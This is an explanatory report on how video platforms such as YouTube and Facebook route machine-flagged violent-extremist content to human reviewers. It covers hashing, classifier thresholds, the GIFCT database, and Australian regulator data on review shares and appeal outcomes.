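# Human review of machine-flagged extremist content on video platforms

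## What happens between a machine's flag and a video's removal?

Video platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok forbid violent-extremist content, which is material that terrorist or other violent extremist groups produce, or that supports or promotes such groups or their acts. Users upload too much video for people to find all such content by watching. In 2023 users uploaded more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to YouTube's *California Assembly Bill 587 Transparency Report*, and between July and September of that year the company removed 163,417 videos for promoting violence or violent extremism. Platforms therefore use software to flag uploads that may break a rule. Removing a flagged video takes a further decision.

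YouTube has long said that people decide whether to remove a flagged video. Its owner, Google, states without exception in its *Transparency Report* that after a flag, "human review verifies whether it indeed violates our policies". That sentence was still online in November 2025, three months after YouTube revised the report's descriptions "to reflect our current practices". YouTube is more careful in its enforcement FAQ, where it says that flagged content "generally" goes to trained reviewers unless the company has a high degree of certainty that it breaks the rules. In the California report, YouTube writes that moderators "may review the content to confirm the decision". These three accounts range from ruling out automated removal to allowing almost any amount of it. Following a single video through the system helps show which is most accurate.

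### What the rule forbids

Suppose a user uploads a two-minute clip in which an armed group kills prisoners, with the group's emblem in the corner of the picture.

YouTube's *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy* bars anything such groups produce, along with anything that praises their violence, recruits for them or displays their insignia to promote them. Its examples include unmodified re-uploads of a group's videos, links to attackers' manifestos, and footage that a perpetrator films during a deadly attack if it shows weapons, violence or injured victims. YouTube decides which organisations count partly by using government and United Nations lists.

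This policy covers criminal organisations as well as terrorist groups, so its removal count includes more than terrorist videos. But extremist groups that no government has listed often fall under the rules on hateful or graphic content instead, and Google leaves those removals out of its extremism figures.

The clip of the killing appears to break the rule, but it may stay up because YouTube exempts material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. YouTube decides case by case, checking first for a breach and then for context. According to Google's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* (2020), YouTube grants no automatic exception to news broadcasts and sets a higher bar for violent criminal organisations, requiring the context to appear in the video's own imagery or audio. In December 2025, YouTube widened the exemption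 in several of its guidelines to include public-interest content (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). Its extremism policy now gives parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over government action as examples of such content.

This exemption is the main reason that extremist content is hard for machines to judge, because the rule depends on what someone meant by showing the footage, and software can measure only pixels, sound and words. The same two-minute clip can be propaganda on the group's own channel, part of a news report, or evidence in an archive of war crimes. Google gives a milder example, in which a citizen journalist posts footage of police or others beating protesters. The video would probably stay online if it included the date and place, but might be removed as gratuitous without them.

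In March 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to question six companies about extremist material. It published summaries of their answers in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025). Asked why it did not scan private files on Google Drive, its storage service, Google replied that automated matching is good at finding specific images but poor at establishing their purpose, and that even human reviewers cannot always tell. It added that extremist material, unlike child sexual abuse material, has no generally agreed definition. Google was defending its choice not to scan, so its answer deserves somewhat less weight. The same underlying difficulty applies to public YouTube videos, although they come with a title, a channel and often a narrator, which private files lack.

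### Fingerprints and scores

YouTube's systems scan the clip as soon as the uploader tries to publish it. They do two rather different things with it.

One is hash-matching. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file, and the platform compares it with the hashes of files it has already found to break the rules. Google told the Australian regulator that YouTube uses MD5 and SHA-256. Both are cryptographic hashes, so identical files always give the same number and files that differ at all give, in practice, different ones. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are the same, but these methods can't detect near-copies.

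A perceptual hash can match altered copies of an image that an exact hash would miss. Software computes it from how the picture looks instead of from the raw data, so two versions of one image get similar numbers. The platform chooses how close two numbers must be to count as a match. PhotoDNA is the best-known tool of this kind. The eSafety Commissioner criticised Google for relying on exact hashes and pointed to the video of the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook identified 800 visually distinct versions of that video within days.

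The other check uses a classifier, a machine-learning model that scores how likely a new item is to break a rule. Engineers train the model on examples that people have labelled, and Google says its teams have reviewed more than three million videos for this purpose. The YouTube classifier that Google described to the regulator works on video, audio and text together. A separate language model covers titles, descriptions, usernames and comments, and other classifiers cover livestreams. Because a classifier has learned from many examples, it can give a high score to a video that nobody has uploaded before. It can also give a high score to a documentary about an armed group, because the documentary contains much of what the group's own videos contain.

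Google later said that the eSafety Commissioner had missed part of this in its criticism. Google sent the regulator more information in May 2025, and the regulator published an addendum to its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025) that July. According to Google, YouTube used classifiers alongside hash-matching throughout the period in question, April 2023 to February 2024, and they caught both new material and variations of known material. Google also disclosed a tool for partial hash matches, but it was used for videos shared on Drive. The regulator noted that it had not asked about technologies other than hash-matching, and it did not change its statement that, on YouTube, Google's hashing detected only exact copies.

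The correction fills a gap in the coverage but does not change what is known about YouTube's hashes. It matters for human review because a classifier that catches an altered copy produces a score, and somebody must decide what score is high enough, whereas an exact hash match shows that the file is the same.

### The shared database

The hash that matches the clip may come from a company other than YouTube. YouTube, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Now an independent non-profit, it runs a database through which member companies share hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. A member that finds such material computes its hash and adds it to the database, with a label giving the reason. The member does not add the video itself or any information about the user who posted it.

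At the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and about 200 text documents (GIFCT, 2025). YouTube contributed more than 45,000 hashes in 2023. Twenty-four member services had connected or were connecting to the database. TikTok was not yet among them; it joined GIFCT in 2025, one of seven new members listed in *Our Impact in 2025* (GIFCT, 2026).

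The criteria for inclusion have broadened. At first members shared only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. In 2019 they added footage by attackers who filmed or livestreamed their violence, and after a review in 2021 they added manifestos and branded propaganda documents. About 91% of hashes now have a label for the type of behaviour, and roughly three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Whether a video glorifies terrorism can depend on the context in which it appears, but the hash keeps the label without that context.

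Each GIFCT member decides under its own rules what to do with a match, so a hash added by one service does not automatically trigger action on another. Google told the Australian regulator that it takes in every GIFCT hash and then reviews whether matching content violates its own policies. That review is a real safeguard if a person does it, but the published answer does not specify who or what does.

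Members can also record whether they agree with a hash and its label. At the end of 2024, about 2% of hashes had any such feedback. GIFCT reports that nearly all of it was agreement, but for the other hashes, the contributing company's initial judgement is usually the only one on record. If that company added an item by mistake, its hash is as available to every other member as a correct one.

### Two cut-offs

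If no hash matches, the platform decides what to do with the video by comparing its score with confidence thresholds. The simplest arrangement has two thresholds. The system automatically removes videos that score above the higher one, queues those that score between the two for human review, and takes no action on those that score below the lower one.

An invented example shows how much the placement of the cut-offs matters. A classifier gives each of 1,000 videos a score between 0 and 1, and 135 of the videos break the rules. The lower cut-off is 0.50. The higher cut-off is 0.95 in the first column below, and the platform has lowered it to 0.80 in the second. For simplicity, the reviewers never make mistakes.

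| | Higher cut-off at 0.95 | Higher cut-off at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 50 | 110 |
| Wrongly removed | 2 | 11 |
| Queued for reviewers | 100 | 40 |
| Queued, and cleared by reviewers | 25 | 16 |
| No action | 850 | 850 |
| Missed (no action, but break the rules) | 12 | 12 |

Moving one cut-off reduces the reviewers' work by 60% and raises wrongful removals from 2 to 11. It doesn't catch any of the 12 missed videos, which all score below 0.50. To catch more of those, the platform has to lower the other cut-off and have reviewers watch more videos. For example, if 20 videos score between 0.30 and 0.50 and 8 of them break the rules, reviewers must watch all 20 to find the 8.

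The percentages that a platform might publish also change, and some of them mislead. Reviewers clear 25 of the 100 videos they see in the first column and 16 of 40 in the second, so the share of flags that people reject rises from 25% to 40% even though the classifier is the same. A machine was first to flag every removed video in both columns, so the share of removals that a machine flagged first is 100% whether people checked most of the flags or few of them. Google reports a figure of this kind for extremism, about 95% for April to June 2022.

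YouTube's own cut-offs are not public. According to the summary of Google's answers to the eSafety Commissioner, which gives no number, the decision depends on the likelihood of a violation, and review may be unnecessary where there is "high confidence". Google's example is an exact match or duplicate of something a reviewer has already found to break the rules.

It is unclear from YouTube's statements whether it ever removes a new extremist video on a classifier's score alone. In the FAQ passage on how it assigns reasons for removal, YouTube writes that a reviewer assesses what the automated systems flag, except for spam and re-uploads. Read alone, that would rule this out. But in the passage about a high degree of certainty, YouTube gives the same two cases only as examples, so there may be others. There is less doubt about comments. Google told the regulator that YouTube removes violating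 comments automatically when its systems detect them, while people review videos and channels that its text tools flag.

### Removal and what follows

If a flagged video goes into the review queue, a reviewer can remove it, leave it up, or restrict it, for instance to signed-in adults. YouTube does not explain in its FAQ whether the public can watch the video while it waits. YouTube reported that 45.71% of the videos it removed from July to September 2023, across all policies and not just extremism, were removed before anyone had viewed them.

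If the reviewer removes the clip, YouTube emails the uploader. A first violation usually brings a warning without a penalty, which expires after 90 days if the uploader takes a short training course. A further violation can bring a strike, which blocks new uploads for a week. A second strike within 90 days blocks them for two weeks, and a third ends the channel. YouTube skips these stages in severe cases, and it terminates any channel whose owner it reasonably believes to be a member of a designated terrorist organisation. A wrong decision can therefore contribute to an upload block or the loss of a channel, particularly for a news outlet or an archive that posts many similar videos.

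When a reviewer confirms a flag, the decision also affects videos that no reviewer will see. YouTube labels the newly confirmed clip and uses it to detect and remove re-uploads and to train its classifiers. It may also share the clip with other Google services. YouTube does not say in the FAQ whether a successful appeal withdraws the clip's hash.

### Where a person comes in

A person can enter this sequence before the platform acts, when the uploader appeals, or later, when somebody checks a sample of past decisions.

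Most people would take YouTube's promise to mean prior human review, in which a person judges the flagged item before the platform acts on it. A natural measure of this review is the reviewer rejection rate, the percentage of reviewed machine flags for which reviewers find no rule violation. Prior review also lets someone apply the context exemption before any harm is done. In April 2026, YouTube wrote on its help page about the exemption that "Our content reviewers assess" whether a video qualifies. By July, it had changed this to "We assess". The change may be mere editing, but the new wording would also be accurate if software made some of the assessments.

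When another account re-uploads a file that a reviewer has already found to break the rules, YouTube removes the copy without asking anyone to review it. It is debatable whether a person has reviewed the copy, but there is a fair argument that one has. With an exact hash match, the copy has the same images and sound as the first file, and for this kind of content YouTube expects the context to be in the images and sound. A second reviewer would have to watch a killing and would see nothing that the first reviewer hadn't.

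A video that matches one a reviewer has already judged still has a new uploader, title and date. The rule may also have changed since then, as it did when YouTube added the public-interest exception. If the first reviewer made a mistake, every match repeats it. The argument that a match has already had human review is weaker still when the original judgement was made at another company under GIFCT's criteria. It fails when a classifier has picked out a variation, which can include a news report with ten seconds of the clip in it, because that is not the video the reviewer judged.

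On a strict reading, removing a duplicate is an automated decision, because no person judged that copy first. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) applies a similar test to the legal notices Google processes, using "automated means" to mean "no human involvement". Google also appears to have left duplicates out of the reviewed group when it told the Australian regulator that 86.4% of one set of machine-detected videos went to reviewers. A company with the same system could publish a much higher figure if it counted the earlier human judgement of the original video as review.

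At least in 2023, uploaders had 30 days to appeal a removal. YouTube states that every appeal goes to human review, which upholds or reverses the decision. The appeal success rate is the percentage of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. It excludes decisions that nobody appealed, and uploaders who have lost interest in their channel or fear drawing attention to it are unlikely to appeal.

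Sample checks avoid that problem, because the platform chooses the cases. The audited error rate is the percentage of decisions found wrong when someone rechecks a sample, whether or not anyone appealed. YouTube has a quality programme that assesses its reviewers' decisions, but the FAQ gives no error rate from it and describes no equivalent check on automated removals. YouTube does publish the Violative View Rate, which is based on a sample. Reviewers check a sample of watched videos, and YouTube uses their findings to estimate the share of all views that went to videos it should have removed. The rate measures what the system missed, so mistaken removals, such as the removal of a documentary, do not raise it.

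## Does a person check every extremist video the machine flags?

YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos in June 2017, and from the start it presented human reviewers as part of the process. It wrote in *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online*, posted later that year, that the software flags a video and then escalates it "for human review". YouTube also reported that over 83% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the previous month came down before any person had flagged them, and that its teams had reviewed more than a million videos to give the software examples to learn from. Neither figure is the review share, the percentage of machine-flagged items that a platform sends to a person.

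In April 2018 YouTube published its first report on how it enforces its rules, covering the last three months of 2017. Meyer (2018), in *AI Is Now YouTube’s Biggest Weapon Against the Spread of Offensive Videos*, reported that YouTube had removed more than 8 million videos in that quarter and that machines had flagged over 83% of them. Unlike the 83% in the earlier post, this figure covers all of YouTube's policies, and most of the removed videos were spam or pornography. YouTube stressed that it was catching extremist videos sooner. In early 2017, only 8% of the extremist videos it removed had fewer than 10 views when it caught them. Once the software was running, more than half did. YouTube added that its systems still needed people to review possible violations.

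Machines had flagged 98% of the videos removed for violent extremism. That figure prompted an objection from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In *Why YouTube Shouldn’t Over-Rely on Artificial Intelligence to Police Its Platform*, Hutt (2018) pointed out that YouTube said people reviewed what the software flagged, but gave neither the standards for that review nor the number of flags that reviewers rejected. Without the number of rejected flags, nobody outside the company could tell whether reviewers were using their own judgement or approving whatever the software had labelled as terrorist propaganda. Hutt wanted YouTube to publish how often flagged videos were removed under each policy.

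Hutt also asked how many videos YouTube had removed without any person having seen them. The company had said in its explainer video, *The Life of a Flag*, that its software sometimes acts by itself, and gave spam as the example. Hutt worried too that the software, which trains on human decisions, may pick up human prejudices about who looks like an extremist. Careless review would make this worse, because a reviewer who approves a mistaken flag also gives the software a mistaken example.

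The 98% figure is out of date, but later figures are close to it. Google's *Featured policies*, a page of its *Transparency Report*, gives 95% for mid-2022. Google told the eSafety Commissioner that the figure was 95.3% for videos uploaded from Australia between April 2023 and February 2024. These percentages cover only removed videos, so they exclude the flags that reviewers rejected.

YouTube's wording has become more careful since 2017 but no more exact. In its enforcement FAQ, as of April 2026, YouTube promises to act on a user's flag only after a trained reviewer has looked at the video. For machine flags, it says only that review "generally" happens, and it doesn't say how often review is skipped.

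### An answer required by law

Australian law allows a regulator to ask a company how much machine-flagged material people review, and to penalise it for not answering. In March 2024, the eSafety Commissioner sent notices under the Online Safety Act to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit, Telegram and X. Each company had 49 days, with extensions for some, to answer questions about how it dealt with terrorist and violent extremist material between 1 April 2023 and 29 February 2024. The regulator chose which statistics to request, whereas a company writing its own transparency report can choose those that suit it. The regulator asked what percentage of the material detected by automated tools went to human review, what percentage of user reports did, and how the company decided.

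Two of the six companies did not answer on time. Telegram replied five months after the deadline, and the regulator gave it an infringement notice for 957,780 Australian dollars. X asked a tribunal to review the regulator's decision to require answers from it. That case was still open when the regulator published its findings in March 2025, which contain no figures on human review at X.

The law required the companies to answer truthfully, but the regulator did not verify their answers and published only summaries of them. The figures are therefore stronger evidence than a company's blog post but weaker than an audit. The table lists the figures for every service that answered.

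| Service | Machine-detected material sent to a person | User reports sent to a person | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 86.4% | 99% | Videos uploaded from Australia |
| Google Drive | 96% | 100% | For machine detections, unique items in shared files |
| Facebook | 4.6% | 83.4% | Australian users, October 2023 to February 2024 |
| Instagram | 3.4% | 87.8% | Australian users, October 2023 to February 2024 |
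| Threads | 3.2% | 59.4% | Australian users, October 2023 to February 2024 |
| Messenger | 0.2% | 39.7% | Australian users, October 2023 to February 2024 |
| Reddit | 66.5% | 100% | Terrorist content, a narrower category |
| Telegram | 65% | 75% | Worldwide |
| WhatsApp | 100% | 100% | For user reports, Australian users in March and April 2024 |

By Google's account, a person does not check every extremist video that YouTube's software flags. About six in seven of these Australian videos went to a reviewer, compared with fewer than one in twenty detections on Facebook and one in 500 on Messenger.

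On every service except WhatsApp, a user's report was more likely to reach a reviewer than a machine's detection was. This is probably because users are poor judges of what breaks the rules and some report videos out of malice, so someone has to find the real violations among their reports. Google told the eSafety Commissioner that people flagged more than 32 million YouTube videos in the six months to September 2021, across all policies, and that it removed fewer than 2% of them after human review. Meta sends a smaller share of user reports to reviewers than Google does, partly because it closes some automatically, such as duplicates.

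A high share for user reports has little effect on YouTube's overall figure, because ordinary users were first to flag only 3.9% of the Australian videos that broke the extremism policy. Priority Flaggers, the charities and government agencies with a special reporting tool, were first to flag another 0.8%, and software found the rest.

### How each company decides to skip review

Google told the eSafety Commissioner that YouTube uses its "high confidence" test to decide whether to skip human review for user reports as well as machine flags. This slightly contradicts the FAQ's promise that a person looks at every user-flagged video before YouTube acts, but the difference affects 1% of cases.

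Meta automates more of these decisions. It told the regulator that it deletes some types of violation immediately and sends others to a reviewer, including cases where someone has to assess the context. Its classifiers also give each detection a confidence score, and if the score is not high, the item "may" go to a reviewer. This applies to new material as well as copies. Meta told the eSafety Commissioner that its systems either delete newly detected images and videos or queue them for a person, depending on the classifier's confidence and other signals. Facebook can therefore delete a video that no person has judged. For user reports, Meta considers how severe the harm would be, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

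At Reddit and WhatsApp, by contrast, high confidence leads to human review. Reddit sends an item to a person when one of its tools is at least 90% confident that it is terrorist content. It also sends matches with hashes that its own moderators have not confirmed, including hashes from other organisations. If a Reddit moderator has already confirmed the same image or video, Reddit removes the copy automatically. WhatsApp told the eSafety Commissioner that it sends material to reviewers when it has a "high level" of confidence in a violation, because identifying violations of its extremism policy requires assessing context.

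Of the two cut-offs described earlier, Meta was describing the upper one, above which software acts alone. Reddit's 90% is the lower one, below which an item's score alone does not put it in the queue. Facebook could therefore automatically delete a new post with a very high score, while Reddit could send the same post to a moderator. The scores come from different models and are not strictly comparable, but the policies plainly differ. A high cut-off for entering the queue also makes it easier to review a large share of the items in it. If WhatsApp's software passes on only the detections it is most confident about, people can review all of them, but outsiders can't learn anything from the 100% figure about the detections that fell short.

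WhatsApp's 100% also leaves out automatic bans carried over from Facebook and Instagram. Meta owns all three platforms, and a ban on either of the other two can extend to the same person's WhatsApp account. WhatsApp told the eSafety Commissioner that this happens without further human review, but only after the regulator had remarked on how many of WhatsApp's bans were overturned on appeal. Since Facebook and Instagram sent so few of their own machine detections to people, some of the carried-over bans may have begun with a decision that no person made.

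Google told the regulator that people review videos and channels to confirm violations, but by its own figure 13.6% of videos did not go to a reviewer. Both can be true, because Google was answering a question about its text tools, and YouTube can recognise an exact copy of a known file without reading any text.

Google's *Featured policies* promises that a person will review every video that machines flag as extremist. This promise is harder to defend, because it holds only if the earlier review of an identical file counts as a review of the copy.

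### What is 86.4% a percentage of?

Google told the eSafety Commissioner that the 86.4% refers to videos from Australia that its automated systems had detected, that went to human review and that "were subsequently confirmed" as violations of the extremism policy. The regulator's heading for the column suggests a simpler measure, the share of all extremist material detected by the tools that went to a person.

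The note leaves two main possibilities for the fraction's denominator. It could be every video the software flagged, or only the videos found to break the rules. A flagged documentary that a reviewer checked and left up would be counted only in the first case.

Google most likely started with confirmed violations and worked out how many of them had gone to a reviewer, for both machine flags and user reports. The note to its 99% figure for user reports is worded almost the same as the note for machine flags. If Google had started from all user reports, the note would mean that reviewers confirmed 99% of them as extremist, yet fewer than 2% of flagged videos were removed after review in 2021. The 2% covers other policies and an earlier period, but that can hardly explain a fiftyfold difference. Google also told the eSafety Commissioner that software screens each user flag, typically in about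 15 minutes, to decide whether a person needs to see it. Such a screen would have little point if it passed 99% of flags to reviewers.

Google described the same 96% figure for Drive in two ways. In one answer, it said that 96% of all unique items its tools flagged required human review. In the note to its table, it described the 96% as items that went to review and were then confirmed as violations. Both descriptions can be exactly right only if reviewers rejected almost none of the items.

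As a hypothetical example, suppose YouTube's software flags 1,500 videos. It automatically removes 136 as copies and sends the other 1,364 to reviewers, who confirm 864 as violations and reject 500. Reviewers have then seen 86.4% of the 1,000 videos that broke the rules and 91% of all the flagged videos. So if Google counted only violations, people may have reviewed more than 86.4% of YouTube's flags. This assumes that every flag led to removal or review, and the share would be lower if some weak flags led to neither. Either way, the number of rejected flags, which Hutt asked for in 2018, can't be calculated from the published percentage.

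Google's count may also leave out some automated removals of extremist videos. In its early years, YouTube recorded what its reviewers did to a video but not why. When its software now blocks an exact copy of one of those videos, YouTube has no reason on record and counts the removal as "Other". Some of these copies are likely to be extremist videos that people have uploaded again. Because the removals are all automatic, including them would lower the share of removals that a person reviewed. YouTube also removes every video on a channel when it closes the channel, whether or not anyone has judged the individual videos.

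The percentage for Australia might not hold elsewhere. YouTube assigns a video to a country by the uploader's IP address, so a propagandist using a VPN can appear to be almost anywhere. YouTube says location doesn't affect how it enforces its own rules, which is a reason to expect similar treatment in other countries. But the mix of groups, languages and copied files must vary from place to place, and the share of flagged videos that a person reviews would vary with it.

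If all of Google's percentages refer to confirmed violations, about 87% of the extremist videos from Australia that YouTube acted on went to a human reviewer. Software was first to flag 95.3% of the videos, and 86.4% of those went to a reviewer. People were first to flag the other 4.7%, and 99% of those went to a reviewer. Nobody at YouTube judged the remaining 13% of uploads, although in many cases somebody had presumably judged an identical file.

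Even the 87% may overstate how often a person reviewed a video before YouTube removed it, which is what most people would understand YouTube's statements to promise. The regulator asked whether material was "sent for human review", not when, so a company could truthfully count a video that it deleted within seconds and had someone check the next day. Meta describes automatic deletion and the review queue as alternatives, which suggests that its reviewers see queued items before any removal. Google did not specify in its answers whether review came before removal.

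Reddit's 100% figure for user reports needs a similar warning, because a report could hardly have been counted unless a person had read it. Reddit users can't report terrorism specifically and have to choose a broader option, threatening violence. Reddit told the eSafety Commissioner that it counted the reports under that option that it later determined might concern terrorist content, and that human staff make this determination before passing a report to specialists.

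### Why YouTube and Facebook are so far apart

YouTube's review share is nearly nineteen times Facebook's. Different denominators could explain part of that gap, but not most of it. The mismatch would exaggerate the gap most if Google counted every flag, YouTube removed everything it did not send to reviewers, and Meta counted only violations. In that case, out of 1,000 flagged videos, YouTube would have sent 864 to reviewers and removed 136 automatically. Even if the reviewers found no violation in nine in ten of the videos they saw, the 86 violations they confirmed would be 39% of all violations, still more than eight times Facebook's share.

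The kind of material counted matters more, because Google's 86.4% covers only videos, while Meta's 4.6% is not limited to video. Meta told the eSafety Commissioner that it runs its detection tools on Facebook posts, comments, stories, group pages and profile pictures. YouTube also has a great many comments and removes extremist ones automatically, but Google's percentage excludes them. If YouTube's software had removed nine comments for every video it detected, including them would lower the review share from 86.4% to less than 9%, without any change in how YouTube treats videos. Google did not publish the number of extremist comments it removed in Australia, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it could be very large.

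Copies could have an equally large effect. If a reviewer judges one propaganda clip and software then deletes 99 copies of it, a company that counts every copy would report a review share of 1%, while one that counts each distinct file once would report 100%. Google counted unique items for Drive, which may partly explain its high share there.

Messenger provides some evidence that copies lower Meta's figures. Meta told the eSafety Commissioner that in ordinary Messenger conversations it used hash-matching to find known extremist material, but no classifiers to find new material. It used neither in end-to-end encrypted conversations, which it cannot read. Most of what its software detected in Messenger conversations must therefore have been copies, and Messenger has the lowest review share of any service in the table.

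Meta's hashing tools also catch more than YouTube's, because they include perceptual hashes as well as exact ones. When a user uploads an altered copy of a known video, Facebook can treat it as a match and delete it. YouTube has to run the same file through a classifier, whose score is more likely than a hash match to lead to human review. This technical weakness, which the regulator criticised, may be one reason for YouTube's high review share.

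The dates also differ. Before October 2023, Meta did not consistently collect the data it needed to separate its services, so its figures cover only the last five months of the period, starting a week before the 7 October attack on Israel. A surge in copied footage after the attack could have temporarily lowered Meta's review share, and it would have had less effect on a figure that also included the quieter months before. Meta did not give this explanation, and its answers don't include enough information to check it.

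Meta's and YouTube's policies still differ. The eSafety Commissioner wrote that new material typically goes to a person because judging it may take context. Meta lets its classifiers delete some new material without human review, and Google has never clearly said that YouTube does so for videos. How much this matters depends on how many of the 95.4% of Facebook's detections that did not go to a reviewer were copies of material a person had already judged. Meta did not give the regulator separate percentages for copies and new material. If nearly all were copies, Meta's treatment of extremist content is closer to YouTube's than the table suggests. If a large share was new, software was deciding by itself whether a clip of an armed group was propaganda or news.

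## How often do people overturn the machine?

Facebook leaves the decision to software alone far more often than YouTube does. How much this matters depends on how often human reviewers would reject the same flags. Skipping review does little harm if they would reject one flag in a thousand, but if they would reject one in three, a platform that skips it is deleting many news reports and documentaries.

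Platforms and regulators use three different rates to describe this kind of disagreement.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejection rate | Machine flags that reviewers reject ÷ machine flags that reviewers judge | Apparently nobody, for extremist content |
| Appeal success rate | Decisions that the platform reverses on appeal ÷ decisions that users appeal | YouTube and Meta, for extremist content in some places and periods |
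| Audited error rate | Wrong decisions in a rechecked sample ÷ all decisions in the sample | Platforms that report error rates for automated moderation under European Union law |

The most direct measure is the share of machine flags that reviewers reject. No platform appears to have published that figure for extremist content, so Hutt's 2018 question remains unanswered. The eSafety Commissioner obtained the share of detections that Google and Meta sent to human reviewers, but the companies' answers on that point don't include the share that the reviewers rejected.

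### Why the 98% figure can't supply the answer

YouTube's first enforcement report showed that machines had flagged 98% of the videos the company removed for violent extremism. This figure doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because it leaves out videos that machines flagged but reviewers decided to keep up.

Suppose the software flags F videos. The platform sends a share r of them to reviewers and removes the rest without review. Reviewers overturn a share q of the flags they check, so they clear F × r × q videos. The platform removes the other F(1 − rq).

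Now take three imaginary platforms. On each of them, people were first to flag another 2,000 videos that the platform removed.

| | Flags (F) | Share reviewed (r) | Share of those rejected (q) | Cleared by reviewers | Machine-flagged removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, full review | 100,000 | 100% | 2% | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Poor software, full review | 196,000 | 100% | 50% | 98,000 | 98,000 |
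| No review | 98,000 | 0% | None to reject | 0 | 98,000 |

Suppose several platforms each remove 100,000 videos, 98,000 of which were flagged by machines. Each can truthfully report that machines flagged 98% of the videos it removed. On a platform with poor software, half the machine flags are wrong, so reviewers also clear another 98,000 flagged videos. A platform without human review overturns no flags, and nobody knows how many of its removals were mistakes.

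The share of human-reviewed flags that reviewers reject is q = (1 − M/F) ÷ r, where M is the number of machine-flagged removals, F is the total number of machine flags, and r is the share of those flags that people review. YouTube publishes neither F nor a worldwide r for extremist content.

Even with the review share that Google gave for Australia, its published percentages don't show whether the software is nearly always right or usually wrong. Google's 86.4% is most likely the share of confirmed violations that reviewers saw, which in the same notation is r(1 − q) ÷ (1 − rq). That expression equals 86.4% if reviewers see 86.6% of the flags and reject 2% of them, if they see 92.7% and reject 50%, or if they see 98.5% and reject 90%.

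Even a published rejection rate would need careful reading, because it depends on the platform's cut-offs. Reviewers who simply accept every flag would also lower it.

### What happens to users' flags

The closest figure to a rejection rate that Google gave the eSafety Commissioner was for flags from people. YouTube removed fewer than 2% of the videos that people flagged over six months of 2021, across all policies. This isn't quite a rejection rate, because the software that screens users' flags may have kept some of the videos from reviewers. If it closed the flags on half of them, reviewers removed up to 4% of the videos they watched. Reviewers can also put an age limit on a video instead of removing it, and that video would be among the more than 98% that stayed up.

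Users give terrorism as their reason for millions of flags a quarter. YouTube counted 6.3 million such flags from July to September 2023 and 6.8 million in the following three months, an increase of 8%. Over the same two quarters, the number of videos it removed for violent extremism more than doubled. By September 2025, the quarterly count of terrorism flags on Google's flagging page was 5.5 million, about 6% of all human flags.

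In Australia, people were first to flag 4.7% of the videos that broke the extremism policy. If that share held worldwide in the last quarter of 2023, about 17,000 removals began with a person's flag, compared with 6.8 million flags for terrorism. Dividing removals by flags would be wrong, because many users may flag the same video and reviewers check it against every rule, whatever reason the user chose. But the gap is large enough that most of the flags must have been repeats, mistaken, malicious, or aimed at videos that broke some other rule.

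None of this can substitute for the missing rate on machine flags, because YouTube chooses the score at which its software flags a video but has no such control over what users report. Reviewers could reject 98% of user reports and 5% of machine flags, or they could reject far more of the machine flags.

### Appeals in Australia

Appeals are the only form of overturning with figures specific to extremist content. The eSafety Commissioner asked each company how many users had appealed, how many had succeeded, and whether an automated tool or a user report had first alerted the company. All figures below are for Australia. Meta rounded its counts, so the percentages calculated from them are approximate.

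| Service | First alert | Appeals against removal | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Automated tools | 251 | 17 | 6.8% |
| YouTube | User reports | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Facebook | Automated tools | 42,000 | 3,400 | 8.1% |
| Facebook | User reports | 6,400 | 600 | 9.4% |
| Instagram | Automated tools | 35,000 | 2,900 | 8.3% |
| Instagram | User reports | 700 | Fewer than 100 | Under 15% |

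Appeals succeeded at similar rates whether the removal began with a machine detection or a user report. Facebook sent 83.4% of its user reports to a human reviewer, compared with 4.6% of its machine detections. Removals that began with a user report were still overturned slightly more often on appeal, which is surprising if human review filters out many mistakes. YouTube had only 20 appeals after user reports, too few for a comparison.

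The rates for machine-detected material are also similar, at 6.8% for YouTube and 8.1% for Facebook, although YouTube sent far more of it to reviewers.

At least part of the similarity in success rates on appeal seems more likely to come from how Meta divides its cases than from reviewers catching few of the machine's mistakes. Meta says its software decides the cases it is confident about, which are probably mostly copies and blatant propaganda, and leaves the harder ones to people. User reports probably include more borderline posts as well. People could therefore have the same success rate on appeal as the software even if they were much better judges.

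The similar percentages also describe different events. A reviewer had probably already confirmed most of the YouTube videos behind those 251 appeals, so a successful appeal usually meant one person overruling another, whereas on Facebook it usually meant a person overruling software. The Facebook figure is therefore more relevant to how often people overturn the machine, though it covers only removals that someone appealed.

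The results differ for account bans. Facebook users made about 500 appeals against bans for extremism that began with automated detection, and about 300 succeeded. That is 60%, but because both numbers are rounded to the nearest hundred, the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 78%. Roughly half of the 200 or so appeals against bans that began with user reports succeeded. On Instagram, the success rate for bans that began with automated detection was about as high. People who have lost a whole account have more reason to appeal than people who have lost one post, and those with a good case may be the ones who persist. A ban may also rest on several decisions, any of which could be wrong. Meta did not explain why the results for bans and posts differ.

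Google reported no appeals against YouTube bans for extremism in Australia. YouTube lets the owner of a closed channel appeal, so either nobody did in eleven months or Google counts these appeals elsewhere. Google reported 18 appeals worldwide against removals from Google Drive, one of which succeeded.

### The same company in another country

Appeals against Meta's removals succeeded more often in the United States than in Australia, where the rate was about 8%. Meta's *California Assembly Bill No. 587-22677 Terms of Service Report* (2023) covers Facebook and Instagram in the United States from July to September 2023. Under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which includes organised hate as well as terrorism, Meta removed 682,200 items, 651,600 of them by automation. Users appealed 31,000 times and Meta restored 6,700 items, a success rate of 22%.

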